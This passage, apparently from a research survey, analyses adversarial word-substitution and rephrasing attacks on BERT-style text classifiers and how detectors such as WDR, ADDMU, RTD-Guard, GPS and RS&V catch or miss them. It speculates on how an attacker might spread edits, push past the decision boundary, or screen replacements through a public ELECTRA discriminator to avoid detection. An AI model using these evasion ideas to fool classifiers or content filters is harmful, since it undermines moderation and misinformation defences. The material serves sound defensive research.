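$$f(X \cup \{i\}) - f(X) \;\geq\; f(Y \cup \{i\}) - f(Y).$$

They proved this under strict conditions for two kinds of network, neither of which is much like BERT. One is a convolutional network whose filters cover separate stretches of text, and the other is a recurrent network that carries only a single number from word to word.

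Diminishing returns would help a spread attack. Undoing each edit on its own would cause drops that add up to no more than the total shift, so each edit would look less important than it was. The film review shows the opposite pattern, but it is only one text.

A larger test gave mixed results. Wang, Xiong and He (2021) argue in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* that an attacker's edits influence each other and that breaking up the combination defeats the attack. They ran TextFooler on 1,000 news items. Masking a random 40% of the words restored the correct prediction for about half of the adversarial texts, while accuracy on unaltered texts stayed above 90%.

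If every edit were necessary, the figure should be higher, because masking 40% of the words hits at least one of two edits 64% of the time and at least one of five edits 92% of the time. Some edits were therefore probably redundant. But some attacks may have survived because masking does not restore the original word and also removes other words that support the true class. The classifier was also an older convolutional network.

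### Redundant edits

A spread attack needs redundant edits, so that it still works when any one of them is removed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use elections to illustrate this kind of redundancy. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the outcome by voting differently. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, no single voter could have, although the votes together decided the election.

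Chockler and Halpern define a voter's degree of responsibility as $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make this one decisive. Each voter has a responsibility of 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election. By the same measure, the last edit of an attack that stops as soon as the prediction flips has a responsibility of 1. With eight equal edits and a margin of 4.02, the additive model gives each edit a responsibility of 1/3, because a detector would have to mask three of them to restore the correct prediction.

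The same problem arises in research on explaining neural networks. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a small network whose output is in effect $\min(i_1 + i_2, 1)$. When both inputs are 1, setting just one of them to 0 doesn't change the output, so removing one input at a time makes both look unimportant. The gradient doesn't reveal their importance either, because it is zero wherever the sum exceeds 1.

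This effect is called saturation. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) describes it as widespread in image classifiers. It persisted in some networks even after the softmax layer, an obvious possible cause, was removed, so reading logits, as WDR does, may not always avoid it.

An attack could be redundant with only two edits, if each were enough on its own and they still worked together. One-word attacks are easy to find. The one designed by Xu and colleagues succeeded on more than 80% of texts in seven of their eight experiments, and on at least 73% in the eighth. An attacker could look for two such edits in different parts of a text. Masking one would leave the other in place, although the remaining margin might be small enough for WDR to detect the attack.

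Scores for single words also can't fully describe how words act together. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) notes that common methods of measuring importance mix a word's own effect with the effects of its interactions. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) prove that if the true output depends on products of inputs, a model that gives each input one number and adds these numbers up must make errors when predicting the effect of adding or removing inputs. In their calculations, the smallest possible total error grew exponentially with the number of inputs. A model that can assign numbers to groups of inputs can avoid these errors entirely, with at most one group for each product.

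WDR has an easier task, since it only has to tell adversarial texts from ordinary ones. But its scores don't directly measure the effect of removing two words together.

### Why small changes are harder to add up in text

Attacks on images normally spread their effect over many pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps the attack, and the weights have an average size of $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels.

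A text has far fewer words than an image has pixels, and the attacker can't choose how large each change is. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) defines the closest text equivalent to changing every pixel in an image. The attacker may replace every word at once, choosing each replacement from a list of words similar to the original. Some words have no usable replacement, and others have only replacements that move the classifier's output in the wrong direction or too far.

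An edit that a reader hardly notices can also have a large effect on the classifier. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which changing "film" to "films" flipped BERT's prediction. WDR could easily detect such an edit.

Attack designers have also worked to make their changes less spread out. Gradient-based attacks tend to shift the embeddings of all words a little, and the designer must then turn the result back into real words. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2022) adds a constraint that confines the changes to a few words, and the attack still cut GPT-2's accuracy to below 5%. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) describes a method that keeps only the largest changes and raised perplexity, a measure of how unexpected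 a text is to a language model, by 1.09, compared with 4.60 for the standard method. The method also restricted the direction of each change, so changing fewer words may not explain the whole improvement.

### Short texts leave little room

Suppose an attacker may change at most 20% of the words, a common kind of limit. Solving the additive model's condition for the margin gives $M > B/(k-1)$. With a starting margin $B$ of 6.89, an IMDb review of average length allows $k = 43$ edits, so a margin $M$ of 0.17 is enough. An average Rotten Tomatoes text allows 4 edits and requires at least 2.3, while a typical SST-2 sentence allows 3 and requires about 3.5.

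La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, found that the classifier's decision on a long text tended to depend on many words spread evenly through it, while its decision on a short text could depend on very few strongly positive or negative words. A long review gives an attacker more places for small edits, but its scores before any edits probably vary less, so even a moderately influential edit may stand out. A short text leaves little room to spread the effect, but the attacker also has less need to, because WDR has trouble telling short adversarial texts from ordinary ones.

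### The search becomes more expensive

A spread attack also has to use words that matter less to the classifier. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.26 between the average importance of the replaced words and success in adversarial examples written by people. Replacing less important words therefore succeeded less often, but the correlation is weak enough that an attacker could probably still succeed with them.

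Finding the right combination is harder. Lei and colleagues proved that finding the best set of edits is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. A greedy search avoids this problem, but it needs many more queries if it also uses WDR. The median IMDb review has 161 words. With 50 candidates for each word, there are 8,050 possible next edits, and computing WDR's scores for all of them would take about 1.3 million queries.

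An attacker with access to gradients could test far fewer candidates. Lei and colleagues' own attack uses gradients to pick five words at a time and tries their replacements in combination. It took a fifth to a third as long as a greedy search that changed one word at a time, and it succeeded more often. It also continues until the wrong class has a probability of 70%, which is a margin of 0.85. In the additive model, ten equal edits would then be enough for the film review. But the attack still searches for the most damaging combination and does nothing to keep the effects equal.

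### More edits are harder to hide from readers

Each additional edit makes the text more likely to sound wrong. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people original reviews and reviews altered by nine attacks. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21% of the originals. The more words an attack had changed, the more suspicious the text seemed and the less clear its meaning was.

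However, the number of changes did not affect whether participants recognized the original sentiment. The choice of replacements seems to matter more. Participants chose the correct label for 86% of TextFooler's texts but only 55% of BAE's, which is close to chance and much lower than the 84–85% that Garg and Ramakrishnan reported for BAE-R. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, and all nine attacks were designed to fool a classifier rather than to spread their effect. Many mild edits to a long review might therefore be less noticeable.

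Stricter rules about meaning and grammar would leave the attacker with fewer edits to combine. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of a text. The average was 3.28, below the 4 they consider necessary. They then raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points, to under 20%.

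Rewriting whole sentences could get around some of these limits, since it changes many words at once and can keep the text fluent. In one of Lei and colleagues' experiments, an attack that could replace 10% of the words succeeded on about 5% of reviews. When it could first paraphrase up to 60% of the sentences, it succeeded on almost 60% of reviews. But most of the effect could still come from one phrase in the rewritten text.

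The attacker also risks changing the text's meaning. TextFooler turned a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a reader could reasonably take the new version as criticism. If an attacker softens every harsh word in a negative review, the review may become mild, and a classifier that labels it positive may not be wrong.

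## Experiments with attacks that change more than they must

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested WDR against an attack that spreads its effect over many words. The closest tests use attacks that change the text more than is needed to change the prediction. Some keep replacing words until the classifier gives a wrong label with high confidence, and others rewrite whole phrases or sentences. None of these attacks limits how much any single word can affect the classifier's output.

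### Searching past the decision boundary

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) suspected in *ADDMU* that detectors looked better than they were because they relied on the low confidence that models have in their predictions after ordinary attacks.

They checked this with RDE (robust density estimation), the detector that Yoo, Jang and colleagues built on the classifier's internal features. RDE compresses these features to fewer dimensions, estimates how ordinary texts of each class are distributed there, and flags a text that is unusual for its predicted class. The adversarial texts that RDE caught did tend to have a small gap between the top two probabilities, while those it missed had a larger one.

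Yin and colleagues then gave the attacks a stricter goal. A far-boundary attack has to satisfy

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad p_{F(X_{\text{adv}})}(X_{\text{adv}}) \geq \epsilon$$

while keeping the usual limits on similarity and grammar. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.9 for most datasets, so that the classifier would on average be about as confident about adversarial texts as about ordinary ones. DA³ also aims for confident errors, but it trains the model that proposes the words, whereas a far-boundary attack only changes the stopping rule.

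The table shows the share of TextFooler's texts that each detector caught when allowed to flag 10% of ordinary texts by mistake. Each cell gives the figure for the ordinary attack first, then the figure for the far-boundary version. Both attacks targeted BERT.

| Detector | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 64.0 → 31.2 | 95.2 → 82.0 | 73.9 → 66.0 |
| RDE | 62.9 → 31.9 | 96.0 → 71.9 | 72.0 → 31.5 |
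| FGWS | 62.9 → 61.8 | 83.0 → 84.8 | 67.1 → 72.2 |
| Perplexity | 31.2 → 41.9 | 76.1 → 83.3 | 45.7 → 49.9 |
| ADDMU | 67.1 → 62.0 | 99.2 → 97.5 | 78.7 → 72.8 |

The maximum probability detector flags texts whose predicted class has a low probability. The perplexity detector flags texts to which the language model GPT-2 assigns a low probability. ADDMU is Yin and colleagues' own detector.

On SST-2, the stricter goal halved the detection rates of maximum probability and RDE. Perplexity detection improved on all three datasets, probably because the longer search replaces more words or uses stranger ones. An attack that avoids one sign of tampering can therefore make another more obvious. Small differences in the table may mean little, though, because the two versions of the attack were tested on different samples, with 1,290 ordinary adversarial texts and only 295 far-boundary ones on SST-2.

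The effect also depends on the attack and the dataset. With BAE on SST-2, detection by maximum probability fell from 45.1% to 12.8%, and detection by FGWS, which had held up against TextFooler, fell from 37.6% to 20.4%. With BAE on Yelp, maximum probability and RDE each caught about one percentage point more than before.

### Why "worse than random" is too strong

Yin and colleagues write that RDE and a second detector perform worse than random guessing on far-boundary texts, because their F1 scores are below 50, which is what a coin flip would get on a balanced test set. But a coin flip would also wrongly flag half of all ordinary texts, while these detectors were allowed to flag only 10% of them. Random guessing under the same limit would catch 10% of the attacks, for an F1 of about 17.

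On TextFooler's far-boundary texts from SST-2, RDE had an F1 of 45.0. About three quarters of the texts it flagged were adversarial, but it missed two thirds of the attacks, which is a serious failure for a detector. Its score still contains useful information, since its AUC was 81.5, compared with 50 for guessing.

The maximum probability detector had an AUC of 81.9 on the same texts, so the classifier was still usually less confident about them than about ordinary texts. The attack had not gone far enough to remove this difference in confidence.

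The remaining difference may be larger for a detector that uses logits. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a margin of only 2.2 between the logits, while the unaltered film review in Mosca and colleagues' example had a margin of 6.89. WDR might therefore still catch many far-boundary texts. Yin and colleagues list WDR among the detectors whose limits they say they show, but they report no results for it. They compared only detectors that need no adversarial texts for training, and WDR needs them.

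Another of their experiments suggests that such training may not carry over well to other kinds of attack. They retrained BERT on adversarial texts from SST-2 and attacked it again. After training on ordinary adversarial texts, the ordinary attack succeeded 87.2% of the time and the far-boundary attack 82.3%. After training on far-boundary texts, the figures were 90.2% and 77.1%. Each kind of training helped most against its own kind of attack. WDR could have a similar problem, because it learned from attacks that stop as soon as the prediction changes.

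### Confident errors do not require many words

In the additive model, a text with a starting margin of 6.89 needs five equal edits to reach a probability of 0.9 and survive the masking of any one of them. But the edits in a far-boundary attack don't have to be equal, and Yin and colleagues do not report the average number of words changed. Their three printed examples change one, two and three words.

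In the example with one changed word, a news item about a video game awards show, the ordinary attack replaced "Video" with "tv" and made the classifier 57% confident in the wrong class. The far-boundary attack instead replaced "Game" with "play", which made the classifier 90% confident. This attack was stronger but still changed only one word, so masking "play" could well undo it.

The example with two changed words looks more like spreading. The ordinary attack changed "the Steelers still rock" to "the Steelers still trembles" and reached 57%. The far-boundary attack also replaced "still" with "again" and reached 95%. It is unclear whether either edit alone would have been enough.

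The extra confidence had only small drawbacks for the attacker. TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.1% to 94.8% on SST-2 and from 81.4% to 77.4% on AG News. It needed 14% more queries on SST-2, 10% more on AG News and 4% more on Yelp.

Readers noticed little difference either. Yin and colleagues asked people to rate how well the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 to 5, and averaged the ratings over TextFooler, BAE and an attack that introduces typos. The average fell from 3.96 to 3.90 on SST-2 and from 4.11 to 4.08 on Yelp. In the TextDefense experiments, where attacks also continued past the first flip, grammar got steadily worse as the confidence target rose. But those targets went well beyond 90%, where Yin and colleagues' attacks stopped.

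### ADDMU: masking many words at random

ADDMU (adversary detection with data and model uncertainty) is based on the idea that a classifier can be confident about a text, yet its prediction can still change when the classifier or the text is disturbed. ADDMU disturbs each separately.

ADDMU disturbs the classifier with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a neural network. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but ADDMU keeps it on. It runs the text through the network ten times with 20% of the units switched off and takes the variance of the class probabilities as the model uncertainty.

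To disturb the text, ADDMU makes 100 copies and masks random words in each. It masks about 10% of the words in the first 25 copies, then 20%, 30% and 40% in the other groups of 25. The data uncertainty is the average probability that the originally predicted class $y^*$ loses its place to other classes:

$$\mathrm{DU}(X) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - p_{y^*}(X_i)\right)$$

Here $X_1, \ldots, X_N$ are the masked copies. For both the model uncertainty and the data uncertainty, ADDMU then finds the fraction of known ordinary texts whose uncertainty is at least as high as this text's. It multiplies the two fractions and flags the text if the product is very small.

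ADDMU detected 62.0% of TextFooler's far-boundary texts from SST-2, about twice as many as maximum probability or RDE. An appendix table gives 59.4% for the same setting. Dropout alone detected 54.4%, and random masking alone detected 55.4%.

Random masking also helped other detectors. When Yin and colleagues averaged the RDE score over randomly masked copies of a text, RDE's detection rate on TextFooler's far-boundary texts rose from 31.5% to 61.5% on Yelp and from 71.9% to 90.8% on AG News. On SST-2 it rose only from 31.9% to 36.6%.

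ADDMU was less reliable in some other settings. With RoBERTa as the victim classifier on SST-2, its detection rate for TextFooler fell from 78.4% to 54.6% when the attack continued past the decision boundary. Maximum probability detected 55.3% of the same texts, although ADDMU had the higher AUC. ADDMU also needs at least 110 runs of the classifier for each text, while WDR would need about 20 for an SST-2 sentence of average length.

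These attacks were designed to get past detectors that rely on low confidence, not past ADDMU. An attacker who knew about ADDMU could look for texts whose wrong prediction stays the same under random masking, but Yin and colleagues did not test such an attack.

### Undetected texts that had changed their meaning

ADDMU detected only 45.9% of BAE's ordinary adversarial texts on SST-2. Yin and colleagues suspected that many of the texts it missed were not adversarial, because the attack had changed their actual sentiment. In one example, BAE had replaced "a bright sheen" with "a bad sheen".

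They asked three crowdworkers to label each altered text as positive or negative. The table gives the share of texts whose sentiment had reversed, according to the workers.

| Dataset and attack | Reversed among texts ADDMU caught | Reversed among texts ADDMU missed |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 12.9% | 36.0% |
| SST-2, BAE | 13.6% | 59.7% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 21.1% | 41.1% |
| Yelp, BAE | 22.9% | 42.5% |

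Combined with ADDMU's detection rates, these figures imply that the sentiment had reversed in about 39% of all BAE's texts on SST-2 and about 20% of all TextFooler's. This broadly agrees with Dyrmishi and colleagues' results, in which participants misjudged BAE's texts far more often than TextFooler's.

Without the reversed texts, ADDMU's detection rate on SST-2 would rise from 46% to about 65% for BAE and from 67% to about 74% for TextFooler. The gap between the two attacks would shrink from 21 percentage points to about 9.

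Yin and colleagues do not report how the workers labelled the unaltered texts, so some of the reversals may be ordinary disagreement among readers. But Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators misjudged at most 10% of unaltered texts, which is too little to explain a reversal rate of 59.7%.

A spread attack would need the same check. An attack that searches for a confident error is likely to favour words that actually change the sentiment, because these words raise a good classifier's confidence in the new label. The detection rate could then be low because the meaning changed rather than because the edits were well hidden.

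### Rewriting phrases with a language model

An attacker can also change many words by having a language model rephrase the text. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents a four-step attack called TREPAT that does this.

1. Split the text into sentences or long phrases.
2. Ask a language model for five rephrasings of each piece, usually in a less formal style.
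3. Compare each rephrasing with the original and break it up into separate changes. One rephrasing yields "rise of" → "surge in", "is resulting in" → "has caused" and "discontent" → "unease".
4. Combine the changes by beam search, keeping the five versions that most lower the probability of the true class, until the prediction flips.

They also tested a simple version that skips the last two steps and uses the rephrasings whole. Each attack had only 50 queries per text, because a social media platform would probably block someone who submitted hundreds of versions of a post. The table shows success rates against BERT classifiers, with BERT-Attack for comparison.

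| Task | Average length in words | BERT-Attack | TREPAT | TREPAT with whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda in news sentences | 24 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact-checking of claims | 41 | 30.9% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours in Twitter threads | 320 | 5.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Extremely partisan news articles | 709 | 0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

BERT-Attack never succeeded on the long articles because it first removes each word in turn to rank them, which uses up its 50 queries. A variant that changed words in random order succeeded on 11.0% of the articles.

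Whole rephrasings succeeded more often than TREPAT's smaller changes but were less similar to the original. On the propaganda sentences, their average similarity in meaning was 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for TREPAT.

Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best competing attack for each task and classifier. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's version as closer in meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. They preferred its language in three of the four tasks, though by small margins in two. In the fourth, fact-checking, they found the competitor's language more natural 60% of the time. Because the linguists only judged the versions against each other, these results don't measure whether either was good enough.

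One successful rewrite turned "we failed to recall that they know nothing at all about catholicism" into "we forgot that they don't have a clue about catholicism". Most of the words that carry the meaning are different, but the sentence makes the same claim. A word-by-word attack could hardly produce this rewrite. Other rewrites were odd, such as one that turned "sleipnir has eight legs" into "sleipnir has eight hooves!"

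TREPAT is still not a spread attack. It stops as soon as the classifier's decision flips, so its last change is pivotal, as in BAE. Przybyła and colleagues split the rephrasings into smaller changes partly because a good adversarial example may differ from the original by a single word. In the long news articles, even the whole rephrasings left about 98% of the characters unchanged, so the effect came from a small part of the text.

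A pivotal phrase may still be harder for WDR to find than a pivotal word. If the attacker's phrase has four words, masking one might leave enough of the phrase to keep the prediction wrong. Przybyła and colleagues did not run WDR or any other detector of adversarial text, so this is a guess.

Attacks that rewrite text can have much higher success rates against hate speech classifiers. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* lists a 2023 attack that gave a language model a few examples to imitate and fooled the classifier HateBERT with 90.7% of its texts. In another of the paper's examples, a classifier labelled "I want to kill you" as hate speech, but not "I would love to send you to heaven today". No word in the second sentence is obviously an attacker's, but the classifier's output might still depend heavily on one of them.

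### Changing every word at once

Some older attacks spread their changes over the whole text by design. Roth and colleagues list four attacks from 2018 to 2020 that alter all eligible words or characters at once instead of working through them by importance. One replaces each character, with a fixed probability, by a look-alike, and another replaces characters with typical typing errors.

These attacks keep editing after the classifier's prediction first changes, so the final text may contain many unnecessary edits. But they change far too much for a reader to overlook, and they are not designed to balance the effects of their edits, so two or three of the altered words may still account for the error.

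### Classifiers built from larger language models

Most of these experiments attack BERT or its relatives, but Przybyła and colleagues also attacked classifiers fine-tuned from Google's Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. These larger classifiers were not always more robust. On the propaganda sentences, rephrasing the whole text fooled them 73.3% and 74.8% of the time, compared with 56.3% for BERT, although the successful texts were also less similar in meaning to the originals. On fact-checking, the smaller Gemma model was harder to fool than BERT, with attacks succeeding 56.5% of the time compared with 64.4%.

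WDR can work with a classifier that generates its label as text. For T5, *RedHerring Attack* takes the logits of the possible label words, such as "positive" and "negative", at the position where the model generates its answer. This made WDR usable but did not prevent false alarms. WDR was right on 73.3% of unaltered texts from Rotten Tomatoes and 72.8% from SST-2, but after the RedHerring attack it was right on only 5.4% and 3.9%.

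T5 and these Gemma models are small by the standards of 2026. Current language models would probably be better at both classifying and rewriting texts, and it is hard to predict which side would gain more.

### Attacks that include the detector in their search

A more direct test lets the attack query the detector while it chooses words. Wang and colleagues, who ran the random-masking experiment on news items, did this with FGWS, using five published attacks against an older convolutional network on AG News. The protected classifier labelled 75.8% to 80.0% of the attacked texts correctly when the attacks ignored FGWS, but only 42.7% to 50.9% when they could also query it, which is not much better than with no detector. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks avoided rare words.

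Their own detector, which replaces many words at random and combines the resulting predictions, did much better than FGWS. Under the same conditions, the classifier it protected labelled at least 81.4% of the texts correctly. FGWS's failure therefore doesn't show that every detector fails once an attacker can query it.

RedHerring is the closest published attack on WDR itself, but it raises the detector's score to cause false alarms. Rusert also tried a version that no longer had to keep the classifier's label correct. Against WDR, this version lowered the classifier's accuracy by an average of only 2.4 points on AG News and 5.1 points on Rotten Tomatoes, so making a text look suspicious to WDR rarely made the classifier err. Nobody seems to have tried an attack that makes the classifier err while lowering WDR's score.

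No published attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to penalize the influence of single words either. Recent detectors such as GPS, from Tuck and Verma, and RTD-Guard were tested by their designers against existing attacks. Testing Mosca and colleagues' prediction would require an attack that masks each word in turn and scores a candidate edit by the smallest margin the wrong class retains. The attacks described here score an edit by how much it lowers the probability of the true class.

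## How detectors can work when no single word stands out

An attack can keep the prediction wrong whichever single word a detector masks and still fail when the detector masks several words together.

### Masking several words at once

Suppose that, under the additive model, five equal edits had produced the attacked film review in Mosca and colleagues' example. The margin was 6.89 for the right class before the attack and 4.02 for the wrong class after it, a total shift of 10.91, so each edit would account for about 2.18.

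| Edited words masked | Margin of the wrong class | Probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.02 | 98% |
| 1 | 1.84 | 86% |
| 2 | −0.34 | 41% |
| 3 | −2.53 | 7% |
| 4 | −4.71 | 1% |
| 5 | −6.89 | 0.1% |

Masking only one of the five edited words never restores the correct prediction, but masking any two does. Masking all five makes the classifier as confident in the correct class as it was before the attack.

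The detector still has to find the edited words. A 200-word review contains 19,900 pairs of words and about 2.5 billion groups of five, far too many to try. If an attack edited five words, five words picked at random would include two or more of them only about once in 200 tries. The detector therefore needs to rank words by how suspicious they are, or change so much of the text that the choice of words hardly matters. Ranking words by their influence on the classifier works less well the more evenly an attack spreads its effect.

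### RTD-Guard: masking the words that look out of place

RTD-Guard, the detector from Zhu and colleagues, ranks words by how badly they fit their context. It relies on ELECTRA, a language model from 2020. In ELECTRA's training, one network replaced about 15% of the tokens in ordinary text with plausible alternatives, and a second network, the discriminator, learned to tell replaced tokens from original ones. Word-substitution attacks leave similar replacements behind, so the discriminator can look for them without any further training. The detector works in four steps:

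1. ELECTRA's discriminator estimates for each token the probability that it is a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities, all at once.
3. It queries the victim classifier twice, with the original text and with the masked text, and compares the probabilities of the class predicted for the original.
4. It squares the difference and flags the text if the result exceeds 0.09, which means that the probability changed by more than 30 percentage points.

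On AG News texts altered by BAE, RTD-Guard had an AUC of 97.8, compared with 95.8 for WDR. It matched or beat all six competing detectors on every measure in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack. The exception was the stricter variant of TextFooler on IMDb, where WDR and RDE both did better. RTD-Guard's AUC averaged only 1.6 points higher than WDR's, but it was much faster, processing 2,444 news items in 35 seconds, while WDR took 384 seconds. ELECTRA took about half of the 35 seconds, and the two queries took the rest.

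In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the attacker changed 11 words in a news item about an Olympic cyclist, including "medal" to "decorating" and "Wednesday" to "Domingos". The classifier then labelled the item science and technology instead of sports, with 63% confidence. After RTD-Guard masked parts of five edited words and left the other six edits in place, the classifier labelled the item sports again, with 98% confidence.

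So a detector doesn't need to find every edit. But in the example, one mask might have been enough instead of five, because at 63% confidence the text was still close to the decision boundary. The edits were also easy to spot. A spread attack would use milder words and leave a larger margin.

The detector works about as well however it removes the suspicious words. Zhu and colleagues also tried deleting them, replacing them with the unknown token, and filling the gaps with a language model. On AG News, the AUC was between 96.3 and 98.4 with all four methods.

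### Why odd words are safer to mask than important ones

GradMask raises more false alarms when it masks several words, because the words with the largest gradients tend to carry the meaning. RTD-Guard masks the oddest words instead. In ordinary text, these are more often names, rare terms and connecting words, according to Zhu and colleagues, so masking them usually leaves the meaning intact. In their tests, RTD-Guard's F1 stayed stable or rose as the number of masks increased.

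The additive model gives a rough estimate of how many more edits the additional masks force the attacker to make. Suppose the attacker reaches a margin of 4.02 in the film review and wants to keep the change in probability below RTD-Guard's threshold. Four equal edits are enough if the detector masks one edited word, but the attacker needs 17 if the detector masks five. Seventeen edits would change 8% of the words in an average IMDb review but 40% of those in an average AG News item. The defender could respond by masking more words, at least until the masks start to remove the meaning.

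This calculation assumes that all five masked words were edited. More edits give ELECTRA more chances to find one, but fluent edits may not look odd. With the smallest version of ELECTRA, the AUC on AG News was 97.7 for TextFooler's texts and 95.2 for BAE's, probably because BAE's replacements fit their context better. With the largest version, the two were almost equal, at 98.4 and 97.8. That version can evidently find BERT's replacements, but current language models can rewrite whole sentences much more naturally. TREPAT's rewrite of the sentence about catholicism, for example, contains no word that is obviously out of place. If ELECTRA's five highest-scoring words have nothing to do with the attack, masking them may change very little.

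Other detectors also have trouble with replacements from language models. *Alert-ME* (2023) presents a detector based on methods for explaining a classifier's decisions. It beat WDR in 53 of 56 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack, and its accuracy was above 90% on every attack except BAE, which gets its replacement words from a language model.

Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who queries the victim classifier but does not try to evade the detector. But RTD-Guard uses a public ELECTRA discriminator without changing it, so an attacker could download the discriminator and, without querying the defended system, reject every replacement it scores as suspicious.

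### GPS: how far the text moves inside the classifier

Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), from Tuck and Verma, measures how much removing one word changes the classifier's internal representation of the text, so it does not require the prediction to change.

GPS first averages the outputs of the classifier's last layer over all tokens, which gives one list of numbers $\mathbf{e}$ for the whole text. It then ranks the words by gradient and masks the top 20, one at a time. For each masked word $k$, it computes the new average $\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_k$ and the sensitivity

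$$s_k = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{e} \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{e}}_k}{\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert \, \lVert \tilde{\mathbf{e}}_k \rVert}.$$

The sensitivity is zero if the representation's direction stays the same, and it increases as the direction changes more. A small recurrent network takes the sensitivities and importance scores as input, in word order, and classifies the text as adversarial or not. GPS needs access to the classifier's internals, and the recurrent network needs labelled adversarial texts for training.

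Tuck and Verma tested GPS with three datasets, three attacks and two classifiers. Adversarial texts moved 1.89 times as much as ordinary ones on average. This ratio hardly changed when they chose the words in other ways. It was 1.93 for the words with the largest gradients and 1.88 for 20 random words.

If only the edited words were unstable, the ratio should be much higher when gradients select the words than when they are chosen at random, because gradients find edited words far more often. If an attacker edited a tenth of the words and the others behaved normally, the edited words would have to be about ten times as sensitive as ordinary ones to produce a ratio of 1.88 in a random sample. The nearly equal ratios suggest that much of the text becomes unstable, including words the attacker didn't change. TextDefense's results with two random words also suggested this.

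However, the random samples do contain some edited words, since twenty words are almost half of a typical AG News item. Random words were also less useful for detection, despite the similar average. GPS classified 88.5% of texts correctly on average with gradient ranking but only 77.5% with random words.

#### Finding the edited words when there are many

Gradient ranking found most of the edited words in a Yelp review when six or fewer had been edited. Ranking by attention, which estimates how much information flows from each word through the network, did worse as the number of edits grew, finding less than 40% of the edited words in the most heavily edited texts.

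This figure may overstate the detector's problem. A list of 20 words can contain at most 40% of 50 edited words, even if every word on the list was edited, and such a list would be more than most detectors need. On AG News and Yelp, ranking methods that were better at finding the edited words also tended to detect attacks better, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.72. On IMDb the correlation was 0.25 and not statistically significant. Finding the edited words may matter less on these longer texts, where an attack has the most room to spread its edits.

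General instability would help a detector against spread attacks only if those attacks also made texts unstable. Tuck and Verma attribute the instability to adversarial texts lying near the decision boundary. An attack that continued well past the boundary might produce a text as stable as an ordinary one, but Tuck and Verma did not test such an attack.

GPS was also less accurate on BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacements. Its accuracy averaged 83% there, compared with 89% on TextFooler and 93% on DeepWordBug's typos. A detector trained on DeepWordBug reached an F1 of only 64.9 on BERT-Attack, while one trained on TextFooler reached 83.9. A spread attack would be another type that the recurrent network was not trained on.

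### Replacing words at random

A detector can avoid the ranking problem by changing most of the text. Wang and colleagues' Randomized Substitution and Vote (RS&V), the detector that remained effective when attackers could query it, makes 25 copies of each text. In each copy, it replaces random words with synonyms, 60% of the words in news items and 80% in IMDb reviews, but leaves the most common words alone. It then adds up the classifier's logits over all copies and flags the text if the class with the highest total differs from the original prediction.

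With 80% of the words replaced, more than 99% of the copies of the film review would lose at least two of the attacker's five edits. Ordinary reviews usually keep their classification because synonyms preserve most of their meaning. A BERT classifier's accuracy on unaltered IMDb reviews was 91.9% without RS&V and 92.1% with it. On reviews altered by TextFooler, RS&V raised accuracy from 9.5% to 89.1%.

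RS&V might have more trouble with an attack that softened every harsh word a little. RS&V would substitute synonyms of the attacker's words rather than restore the originals. A synonym of "tough" is unlikely to be as negative as "worst", so the classifier could still misclassify many of the copies.

Masking words and refilling the gaps with a language model avoids this dependence on synonym lists. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) treats the shift this causes as a sign of an attack, and reports similar results across different masking rates. In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) mask 30% of the words in each of several copies of the text, refill them with a language model, and choose the class by a vote over the copies' predicted classes. If an attacker has changed the tone of the whole text, however, the language model has to guess the missing words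 from altered context.

#### Voting can confuse the attacker's search

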